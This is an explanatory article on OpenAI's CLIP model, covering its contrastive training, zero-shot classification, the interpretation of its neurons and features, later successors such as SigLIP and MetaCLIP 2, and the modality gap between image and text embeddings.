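# CLIP and its use for finding out what neurons and features respond to

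## What CLIP is and what it means for a neuron to respond to something

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase or sentence into a list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin in a space with many dimensions (between 512 and 1,024 in the models OpenAI released). The information lies in where the arrow points relative to other arrows, and a single number in the list need not mean anything.

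OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with their accompanying text, so that an image and its own caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measures the match by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because both encoders output into one joint space, any image can be compared with any phrase. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. One embeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the phrase with the higher similarity to each photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model on pictures labelled "dog" and "cat" for this task.

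An ordinary image classifier outputs scores for a fixed list of classes but provides no words for what its earlier layers compute. CLIP's text encoder can place any English phrase in the same space as the image embeddings, so a researcher who finds an interesting vector in that space can look up which phrases lie near it. Most of the methods for interpreting CLIP's internals, and for using CLIP to interpret other networks, depend on being able to do this.

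### Neurons in the two kinds of image encoder

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies numbers from earlier layers by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Roughly, a neuron "responds to dogs" if its activation is high on pictures with dogs and low on other pictures.

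A neuron in an image model has many activations for one picture, and how they arise depends on the model's design. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with two types of image encoder: five ResNets and three vision transformers.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one per location. Researchers usually call the whole channel a neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does this and averages over the grid to get one number per image. The average is convenient but can hide a strong local response, since a small dog in one corner can produce a very high activation there and a mediocre average. After the last convolutional layer, CLIP's ResNet has an attention pooling layer. This layer adds the average over all locations as an extra entry, the class token, and uses it to compute how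 much weight each location gets in the final embedding.

A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It adds one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. A linear projection of the class token's final state gives the image embedding. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the attention part, several heads work in parallel, and each adds a weighted sum of information from the tokens to the running representation. The MLP handles each token separately, expanding its vector into a row of hidden units and compressing it again. These hidden units are the transformer's neurons.

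Both parts add to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, calls the running sum the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum and the final projection is linear, the image embedding is also a sum, with a term for every layer that can be split further into terms for single heads. This derivation sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that takes extra care. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) builds its method on this decomposition. Each term is a vector in the joint space, so one can compare it with text.

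This does not work for the ResNet, which also adds each block's result to a running total but applies ReLU after every addition. Suppose an early block contributes +2 to some number and a later block contributes −3. The sum is −1, which ReLU changes to 0, and there is no good way to say how much of that 0 came from each block. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decomposed only the last part of the network, from the final convolutional layer through the attention pooling, where the contributions do add up.

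### Directions, features and crowded neurons

The activations of all the neurons in a layer also form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights on the neurons, for example 0.6 on one and 0.8 on another, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one neuron or as a direction across many. The field has no agreed definition beyond that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes useful properties that a network has found but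 no one has named. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Unnamed properties are a problem for any method that describes features in words, because it will return a description even for a property that has no name.

Single neurons can be worth studying even if features are directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with the axes during training. This applies to the channels of a ResNet and the hidden units of an MLP, but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, and the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing what the model computes. It therefore makes sense to ask what a hidden unit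 responds to, but generally not what a single coordinate of the stream responds to.

Many features don't line up with individual neurons, even where there is a reason for them to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether the three looked alike in some way, they generated images that increase the neuron's activation. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. A neuron like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Labeling the InceptionV1 neuron "cat" would be correct but would leave out the cars.

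One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found an example in the same classifier. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the car feature is instead spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two patterns as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are rare.

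Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers cautioned that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

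Superposition is a theory about polysemanticity, which is something we observe in neurons. The 2026 paper *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that when there are more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons. But the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. For example, if two neurons represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features.

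### Three questions about one neuron

The sentence "this is a dog neuron" can be an answer to any of three questions:

- Which inputs activate it? To find out, researchers run a collection of probe images through the network and record the activations.
- What does it add to the model's output? Here they follow the neuron's output through the later weights to the embedding, and compare the resulting vector with text.
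- Does the model's behaviour depend on it? The usual test is mean-ablation: replace the neuron's contribution with its average over many images and see what the model gets wrong afterwards.

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that, out of 10,000 probe images, the hundred that most strongly activate a hidden unit in a CLIP vision transformer are all photographs of dogs. The vector that the unit adds to the image embedding, however, lies close to the text embedding of "a walk in the park" and nearly at right angles to that of "a dog". This could happen because people often photograph dogs outdoors and training could have exploited the connection. CLIP classifies 95 of 100 dog photographs correctly both before and after the unit is ablated, and its scores for park scenes hardly change, because a dozen other units supply much the same vector. Someone who had seen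 only the hundred photographs might therefore wrongly expect that switching the unit off would stop CLIP from recognising dogs.

Features whose activating inputs differ from their effects on output are easiest to find in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war in the model's output when amplified. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two. Across several models, descriptions based on activating inputs were usually better than output-based descriptions at predicting what would activate a feature and worse at predicting what the feature would do, often by wide margins. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that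 makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that some features represent what a network is about to output, so people go wrong when they look for those features' meaning in the input.

These results come from text models and don't establish how wide the gap is in CLIP, but CLIP has a similar problem. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) starts from the finding that a neuron in the vision transformer adds a negligible amount directly to the output. It influences the output mostly through later attention heads. Removing a neuron also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others compensate. The measured influence through later heads was significant for fewer than 2% of images per neuron,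 so averaging over a whole test set can hide it.

An ablation with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is idle, since the network may use the neuron but still work without it. A strong activation is equally weak evidence that the neuron matters, so "responds to" should describe only which inputs activate it.

### CLIP as the network under study and as the instrument

Researchers use CLIP in two ways. One is to study CLIP itself by looking inside its image encoder. For instance, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron there that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Certain cells in the human brain similarly respond to one person in many different forms.

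In the other role, CLIP supplies words to describe a different network, which may have no connection with language. Oikarinen and Weng's method runs probe images through that network and records a neuron's activations. CLIP scores the same images against every word in a concept set, the list of permitted labels. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations. The network under study contributes only the activations, so all of the label's meaning comes from CLIP.

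So CLIP's errors can look like facts about the network being studied. For example, a classifier might have a neuron that responds to pictures of exactly three objects. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing on a test of counting objects. Its scores for "three" would then not track the neuron's activations, and another word would match better, perhaps "fruit" if many of the probe images with three objects were still lifes. A reader would see the label "fruit" and conclude that the classifier has no unit for counting, when it is CLIP that lacks the ability to count. CLIP's biases can also affect the labels. OpenAI found that a CLIP neuron for the Middle East was associated with terrorism. If that association affects the scores, a neuron in another model that responds only to Middle Eastern streets could be given a label related to terrorism.

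The choice of pictures can also mislead, even when CLIP scores each one well. Oikarinen and Weng tested their labels on a classifier's output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for a named class. They chose labels from 20,000 common words and used a separate text model to measure how similar the labels were to the true names. The average similarity was 0.53 with probe images from ImageNet, the classifier's training set, but 0.37 for the same neurons with images from CIFAR-100, a different collection.

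Sometimes CLIP is both the model being studied and the tool used to describe it, as when Gandelsman and colleagues used its text encoder to describe parts of its image encoder. This removes some of the danger. If what an attention head adds to the embedding has a large positive dot product with the embedding of "a triangle", the head raises CLIP's match with that phrase, because the match is part of what CLIP computes. But CLIP's embedding of "a triangle" may still correspond to something that tends to appear beside the word in captions, rather than to triangles in pictures.

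## How CLIP is trained to match images with text

The position CLIP gives the phrase "a triangle" in the joint space depends on which pictures had those words in their captions. Radford and colleagues found the existing collections of captioned pictures too small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome were high-quality and labelled by crowdworkers, but had only roughly 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of its titles were camera-generated file names, and filtering for pictures with a natural-language title or description in English left only 15 million.

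CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. OpenAI collected them by searching for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. The list of queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often go together, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a database of word meanings.

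The limit per query keeps common subjects from crowding out rare ones. OpenAI only outlined its procedure, but researchers at Meta later turned it into an explicit algorithm, which *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. The algorithm searches the captions for each entry in the list and counts the matches. If an entry has fewer matches than a threshold, the algorithm keeps all of its pairs. Otherwise it keeps each pair with a probability equal to the threshold divided by the count. With OpenAI's threshold of 20,000, it keeps every pair for an entry with 5,000 matches and about one pair in a hundred for an entry with two million.

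This selection has a large effect on accuracy. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, the Meta group's first paper on this, a model trained on 400 million unselected English pairs got 57.4% on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The group's smaller vision transformer got 70.8% when trained on 400 million pairs chosen by the algorithm, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

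### One training step

Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step on batch after batch of N pairs. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768 and went through the whole dataset 32 times, which comes to roughly 390,000 steps. In each step:

1. The image encoder processes the N images and the text encoder the N captions. A linear projection maps each result into the joint space, and the program rescales every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.
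2. The program fills an N by N table with the similarity of every image to every caption. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal. The other entries, about 1.07 billion of them in a full batch, are mismatches.
3. It multiplies the whole table by a number *s*, which the model learns along with its other weights.
4. It turns each row into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total. A row then gives, for one image, the probability of each caption. The program does the same with each column, which gives the probability of each image for one caption.
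5. The loss for a row or column is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true match. The program averages these losses and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average.

Writing x_i for the embedding of image i and y_i for the embedding of its caption, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

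The first fraction is the softmax along a row, and the second is the softmax along a column. The loss is called symmetric cross-entropy because it treats images and captions alike. It is also a contrastive loss, which means it compares a true pair with false ones.

Suppose a batch has only three pairs, and the table looks like this:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
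| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With *s* = 100, the first row becomes 30, 20, 20. The probability of the correct caption is e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + 2e²⁰), or about 0.9999, so the loss is close to zero. Without a multiplier, the probability is e^0.3 / (e^0.3 + 2e^0.2), or about 0.36, which is hardly better than the 0.33 from guessing, even though the model has ranked all three captions correctly.

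A cosine is always between −1 and 1, which limits the probability the model can give the correct caption without a multiplier. Even if every match scored 1 and every mismatch −1, that probability would be only 0.79 in a batch of three and about 0.0002 in a batch of 32,768. A large multiplier raises this limit but also increases the loss when the model is wrong. If the dog photo scored 0.20 with its own caption and 0.30 with the bicycle's, the loss for that row would be about 1.1 without a multiplier and about 10 with *s* = 100. The best multiplier therefore depends on how often the model is right, which changes during training.

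Researchers usually describe the multiplier through its inverse, the temperature. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 (a multiplier of about 14) and let training adjust it. They capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable above that.

### What the loss rewards

Only differences between similarities affect this loss. If the matches in the example scored 0.90 and the mismatches 0.80, every probability would stay the same. The loss therefore doesn't require a photograph and its caption to have nearly the same vector. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space (the modality gap, discussed in the next section).

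The size of the batch also matters. If all 32,767 wrong captions scored 0.20 and the right one scored 0.30, the right one would get a probability of only 0.40, even with *s* = 100. Training pushes each similarity up or down in proportion to the remaining error, so it would still have a strong effect here when it had almost stopped in the batch of three. Among the wrong captions, it pushes hardest on those with the highest scores. A large batch is more likely to contain wrong captions that score almost as high as the right one, such as one about another dog on another beach.

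Sometimes a caption from another image in the batch also describes an image well. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that contrastive training assumes each text is unrelated to every image but its own, an assumption they call "noisy and imperfect". If two photographs of golden retrievers have interchangeable captions, training still treats each photograph's own caption as a match and the other caption as a mismatch.

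The loss also does little to train the model to represent anything that doesn't help tell captions apart. Recognising dogs and a lawn is usually enough to pick out the caption "three dogs on a lawn" from a random batch. This may be partly why CLIP counts badly, although this argument alone doesn't prove it.

### Why OpenAI chose matching over writing captions

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict each image's caption word by word, but had trouble scaling this up. They compared three objectives by how many images a model had to process to reach a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The captioning model used a transformer with 63 million parameters, which already took twice as much computation as the image encoder. It learned three times more slowly than a much simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Learning became another four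 times faster when they kept this simple treatment of text but matched whole captions with images instead of predicting words.

Together, the two steps make training twelve times as efficient. OpenAI's announcement reports a gain of 4 to 10 times from matching in small to medium experiments. Either figure means a large saving in computation, which mattered because the largest vision transformer still took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

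According to the CLIP paper, predicting the exact words of a caption is needlessly hard. One person might caption a picture "Rex at the seaside", another "best holiday ever", and a third with the name of the beach. A model that predicts captions has to divide probability among all of these, while a matching model only has to score the given caption higher than the others in the batch.

### Using the trained model as a classifier

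Zero-shot classification works like one row of the training table, with class names in place of captions. The text embeddings are the same for every image, so one can compute them once and store them. They act as the weights of a linear classifier that the text encoder produces from words alone.

The wording of the class names affects the result. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and one for the birds, and a bare "crane" doesn't distinguish them. In a set of pet photographs, "boxer" means a dog, but the text encoder receives only the word, which can also mean an athlete. Training captions are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues therefore put class names into a prompt template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. For pets they added "a type of pet". Averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates, including some with the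 word "big" and others with "small", raised ImageNet accuracy by a further 3.5 points.

With these aids, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, compared with 11.5% for an earlier zero-shot method, Visual N-Grams. CLIP's score matched that of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP had used. Several successors have since scored around 85%.

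When CLIP classifies an image, it must choose from the list of labels it gets. In a 2021 test, OpenAI used a list with categories of race and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP applied an offensive term to about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or younger. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the figure dropped to about 9%. The pictures and the model were the same, so a bad label can simply mean that the list lacked a better one.

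On most datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the same image features with labelled examples. The image encoder evidently represents distinctions that the text embeddings of class names don't pick out, even with a good template, because those embeddings don't point in the right direction.

### Do captions make visual features more abstract?

CLIP has neurons for subjects like a holiday, a region of the world or an emotion, while older image classifiers had neurons for faces or wheels. Goh, Olah and colleagues argue in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that this follows from aligning vision with text. Models trained on text tend to develop "topic" features, which put "banana", "lemon" and "yellow" close together because the words turn up in similar contexts. For CLIP's two encoders to agree, either the text encoder has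 to lose such features or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. The image encoder does have a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

They call this "inverse grounding". Researchers often hope to ground a language model by also training it on images, so that it understands the world better. In CLIP, the vision model instead learns associations from language, including prejudices.

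Writing a caption also requires knowledge beyond the objects in view. To caption a photograph from a stadium, a person has to recognise the sport, and perhaps the player. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a finding that is consistent with this. In a 2022 study, Ghiasi and colleagues found CLIP features for death and for music that were activated by images that did not look alike.

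Goh and colleagues had access to a variant of CLIP from OpenAI's earlier experiments that was trained to write captions instead of matching them to images. They report that its features "seem pretty similar" to CLIP's. This variant doesn't have to produce the same vector from an image as from a text, but its image encoder does have to supply whatever helps to predict the words. If the features really are similar, then learning from captions is enough to produce them, and the contrastive loss isn't essential.

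The remark is weak support for such a large conclusion, because Goh and colleagues make it only in passing and give no count of matching neurons or measure of similarity. The variant also can't separate the effect of captions from that of the pictures, because images from the web include posters, comics and products with their names printed on them. A network might learn to connect a spider with the word "spider" from such images alone. Training the same encoder on the same images without captions would be a much better test. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may have undiscovered multimodal neurons.

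Language does not change everything about the image encoder. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that colour-selective neurons are distributed similarly in CLIP and in object-recognition models. It also reports neurons that respond to both a colour and its written name, in earlier layers than those that most work on multimodal neurons has focused on. So the argument from captions seems sound as an explanation of why topic-like features would be useful to CLIP, but there is little evidence about how much of CLIP's vision those features account for.

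### What has replaced the 2021 recipe

Most later models still have two encoders and a joint space. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes the work since 2021 as changes to the data, losses or architecture within that design.

**SigLIP**, which Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, changes the loss. Instead of asking which caption in the batch belongs to an image, it asks of every image and caption separately whether they belong together:

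$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and z_ij is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The learned number *b* shifts all the scores. Training starts with *s* = 10 and *b* = −10, so the model at first gives nearly every pair a low probability, which is right for all but N of the N² pairs. In the example of the three photographs, suppose training has reached *s* = 100 and *b* = −25. A match with similarity 0.30 then scores 5, which gives a probability of 0.993, and a mismatch with similarity 0.20 scores −5, which gives 0.007. Neither probability depends on the other pairs in the batch.

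The sigmoid loss saves memory because the program can process the table in pieces without adding up whole rows and columns. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax loss. When they trained both versions on the same data, the sigmoid loss was more accurate with batches below about 32,000, but the two were close when each used its best batch size. SigLIP still scores about eight points higher on ImageNet than the 2021 models of the same size (76.2% against 68.3%), so most of that lead probably comes from the data and the training schedule.

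*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds several more training objectives. During training, a decoder attached to the image encoder learns to write captions and connect descriptions to regions of the image. The decoder is then discarded. OpenAI had given up captioning as too slow, but SigLIP 2 uses it to supplement matching. The last fifth of training adds two losses that use no text. In self-distillation, the encoder receives part of an image and learns to reproduce what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for the whole image. In masked prediction, half of the patches are hidden and the encoder learns to match the copy's features at the hidden places. These additions train the representations of individual patches directly, whereas the 2021 loss used only the final embedding of an image.

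MetaCLIP 2 stays much closer to the original. Chuang and colleagues kept OpenAI's architecture where they could and changed the data, extending the list of entries to more than 300 languages with a separate threshold for each. According to slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, the dataset has five billion pairs, of which about two billion are English. Earlier multilingual models had done worse in English than their English-only counterparts. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in a model the size of OpenAI's largest vision transformer, but in a bigger one, adding the other languages raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%.

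**Perception Encoder**, also from Meta, keeps the contrastive loss but refines nearly all other parts of the training. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise the image resolution in stages, use batches of 131,000 pairs, vary the images' cropping and brightness, and penalize the model if its features change when some patches are hidden. After training on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, they continue with 22 million captioned videos, averaging the embeddings of eight frames from each.

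Their most interesting finding for interpretability is that the final embedding isn't the best representation for many tasks. Features from intermediate layers rivalled those of specialised models at detecting objects, estimating depth and answering questions about images, and the best layer depended on the task. A method that compares only the final embedding with text could miss much of what the intermediate layers represent.

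| Model | Parameters in image encoder | Training data | Objective | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 0.3 billion | 400 million pairs | softmax matching | 76.2% |
| SigLIP So400m (2023) | 0.4 billion | English pairs from Google's WebLI | sigmoid matching | 83.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g (2025) | 1.1 billion | WebLI, 10 billion images, 90% English pairs | sigmoid matching, captioning, self-distillation, masked prediction | 85.0% |
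| Perception Encoder G (2025) | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion pairs, 22 million videos | softmax matching, masking penalty | 85.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 (2025) | 0.6 billion | 5 billion pairs, over 300 languages | softmax matching | 81.3% |

The models differ in size, data and image resolution, so the last column doesn't rank the objectives.

Work from the past year has changed CLIP's method in several ways. *TIPSv2* (2026), presented at CVPR, is a family of image and text encoders meant to match text better with individual image patches. Small models trained to imitate a large one did this better than the large one itself, so the training of the large models was revised. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends SigLIP's loss to video and sound, with one set of weights for all of them. *VL-JEPA* (2025) departs further from CLIP by training a network to predict a text's embedding. It averaged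 52.5 on eight classification datasets, compared with 44.7 for Perception Encoder. Counting repeats, it was trained on 3.6 billion image-text pairs and Perception Encoder on 86 billion.

None of these has clearly replaced the others. SigLIP 2 is still a strong choice for supplying images to a language model. Versions of it took the first nine places in an October comparison, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

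### Which models interpretability papers study

Much of what researchers know about CLIP's internals comes from the models released in 2021. Goh and colleagues concentrated on a mid-sized ResNet called RN50-x4, partly because their technique for generating images that excite a neuron worked poorly on the largest models. Bu and Gandelsman's decomposition, described earlier, is also designed for CLIP's ResNets, a type of encoder that none of the successors above uses. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) examines neurons in LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through OpenAI's ViT-L/14. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains how a newer model, MetaCLIP 2, connects words in a caption with patches of a photograph, but it analyzes the model's scores for particular images and does not survey its neurons.

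Some of the older findings apply more widely than others. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, so these neurons don't depend on one model size or training run. Which people have their own neuron depends partly on chance and, it seems, on how often they appear in the training data, which OpenAI collected in 2019. Neuron 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50-x4 responds to Spider-Man, but unit 244 in another layer or model may not.

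Of CLIP's successors, MetaCLIP 2 is the most likely to contain the same kinds of neurons, since it shares CLIP's loss and most of its design. This is less certain for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder because both combine the patches in an extra attention step at the end, which in Perception Encoder is a whole transformer block. Methods that split the embedding into a sum of contributions from earlier layers, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP, would first have to account for this step. SigLIP 2's patch-level losses might also produce features that would not have been useful in the 2021 models.

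Findings about OpenAI's CLIP models don't always hold for other contrastively trained models. *TRACE* (2026) tested how well such encoders connect abstract silhouettes with words. OpenAI's CLIP did poorly, but SigLIP, which is also trained contrastively, did better. The large SigLIP model got 39.5% right and the base model 31.9%, more than twice the score of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and better than the larger ViT-L/14. SigLIP differs from OpenAI's models in its loss, its data and often its patch size, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the three. Until someone does, it is best not to assume that a weakness found in the 2021 CLIP applies to other contrastive models.

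## What a similarity score between an image and a text can tell you

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the phrase "a dog". This may be an excellent match, even though the scale runs from −1 to 1. Training only rewarded the model for scoring a picture's own caption above the other captions in the batch, so 0.28 is a good score if unrelated phrases get 0.20 but a bad one if they get 0.32. The score doesn't measure the probability that the picture contains a dog or how much of the picture the dog fills, and it may come from the word "dog" on a sign in the picture.

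### The modality gap

Even good matches get low scores because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the joint space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this separation the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, they found that the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. For comparison, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart.

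Each region is also narrow. At the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer, the average cosine between the vectors of two photographs was 0.47, whatever the photographs showed. For two captions in the text encoder, it was 0.51. Networks with random weights produce outputs that are even more alike (0.99 for an untrained ResNet), and each set of random weights clusters its outputs around a different direction. CLIP's image and text vectors therefore lie in separate regions before training begins.

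Training does not close the gap between image and text embeddings. When Liang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on MS-COCO, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. They rotated a second model's text embeddings onto its image embeddings before training it, and its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, showed that the gap doesn't require two kinds of data. They trained two copies of one network, with identical starting weights, on differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP had reached when its training ended, the two sets of outputs moved 0.75 apart. At temperatures above about 0.09, they stayed together. When the temperature is low and an image's own caption isn't ranked first, the loss for that image is roughly the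 highest score among the wrong captions minus the score of its own caption, divided by the temperature. A model that can't correct the ranking can still reduce this loss by making all the scores more alike, which it can do by packing the texts into a tight cluster away from the images.

CLIP often can't correct the ranking because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), using pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more of these attributes, and with complete captions training closed even a large initial gap. On real photographs, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap. The two explanations fit together, since incomplete captions cause the errors and a low temperature increases the loss from them.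 They may not fully explain the gap, as *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports one in an idealised simulation that removed the causes proposed in earlier work.

The gap between image vectors and text vectors limits which scores you can compare. A photograph of a dog can easily be closer to a photograph of a bicycle than to the words "a dog". If a vector from inside CLIP scores 0.5 with some photographs and 0.25 with the best phrase, it may still stand for something words can express. You also can't compare scores directly between models, because the size of the gap varies. *Cross the Gap* (2025) measured a gap of 0.82 in two of OpenAI's CLIP models but only about 0.5 in SLIP, which adds a second contrastive loss to CLIP's.

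### Subtracting the means

The usual remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text. In an invented space with three dimensions, let the embeddings be:

- photo of a dog: (0.87, 0, 0.5)
- photo of a bicycle: (0.87, 0, −0.5)
- "a dog": (0, 0.87, 0.5)
- "a bicycle": (0, 0.87, −0.5)
- "an image": (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Only the third number distinguishes dogs from bicycles, while the first two mostly separate photographs from phrases. The average photograph is (0.87, 0, 0) and the average phrase is about (0.2, 0.84, 0). We then subtract the photograph average from each photograph and the phrase average from each phrase, rescale each vector to length 1, and take cosines again.

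| Compared with the photo of the dog | Raw cosine | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| "a bicycle" | −0.25 | −0.93 |
| "an image" | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.50 | −1.00 |

On the raw scores, the best phrase for the dog is "an image", which would also be the best phrase for the bicycle. Subtracting the means corrects this. Writing μ_I for the average image and μ_T for the average text, the dot product of an image x and a phrase y becomes

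$$(x-\mu_I)\cdot(y-\mu_T)=x\cdot y-\mu_I\cdot y-x\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

The second term is the phrase's average score over all the images, and the third is the image's average score over all the phrases. The last term is the same for every pair. A phrase therefore gets a high result only if it scores higher on this image than it usually does.

The choice of images for the average matters. If they are all photographs of dogs, subtracting the average also removes what their embeddings share because they show dogs. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) used the varied photographs of MS-COCO. Its method needs the subtraction because it builds an image embedding by adding up the embeddings of a few words, and sums of raw text embeddings don't reach the region where the image embeddings are.

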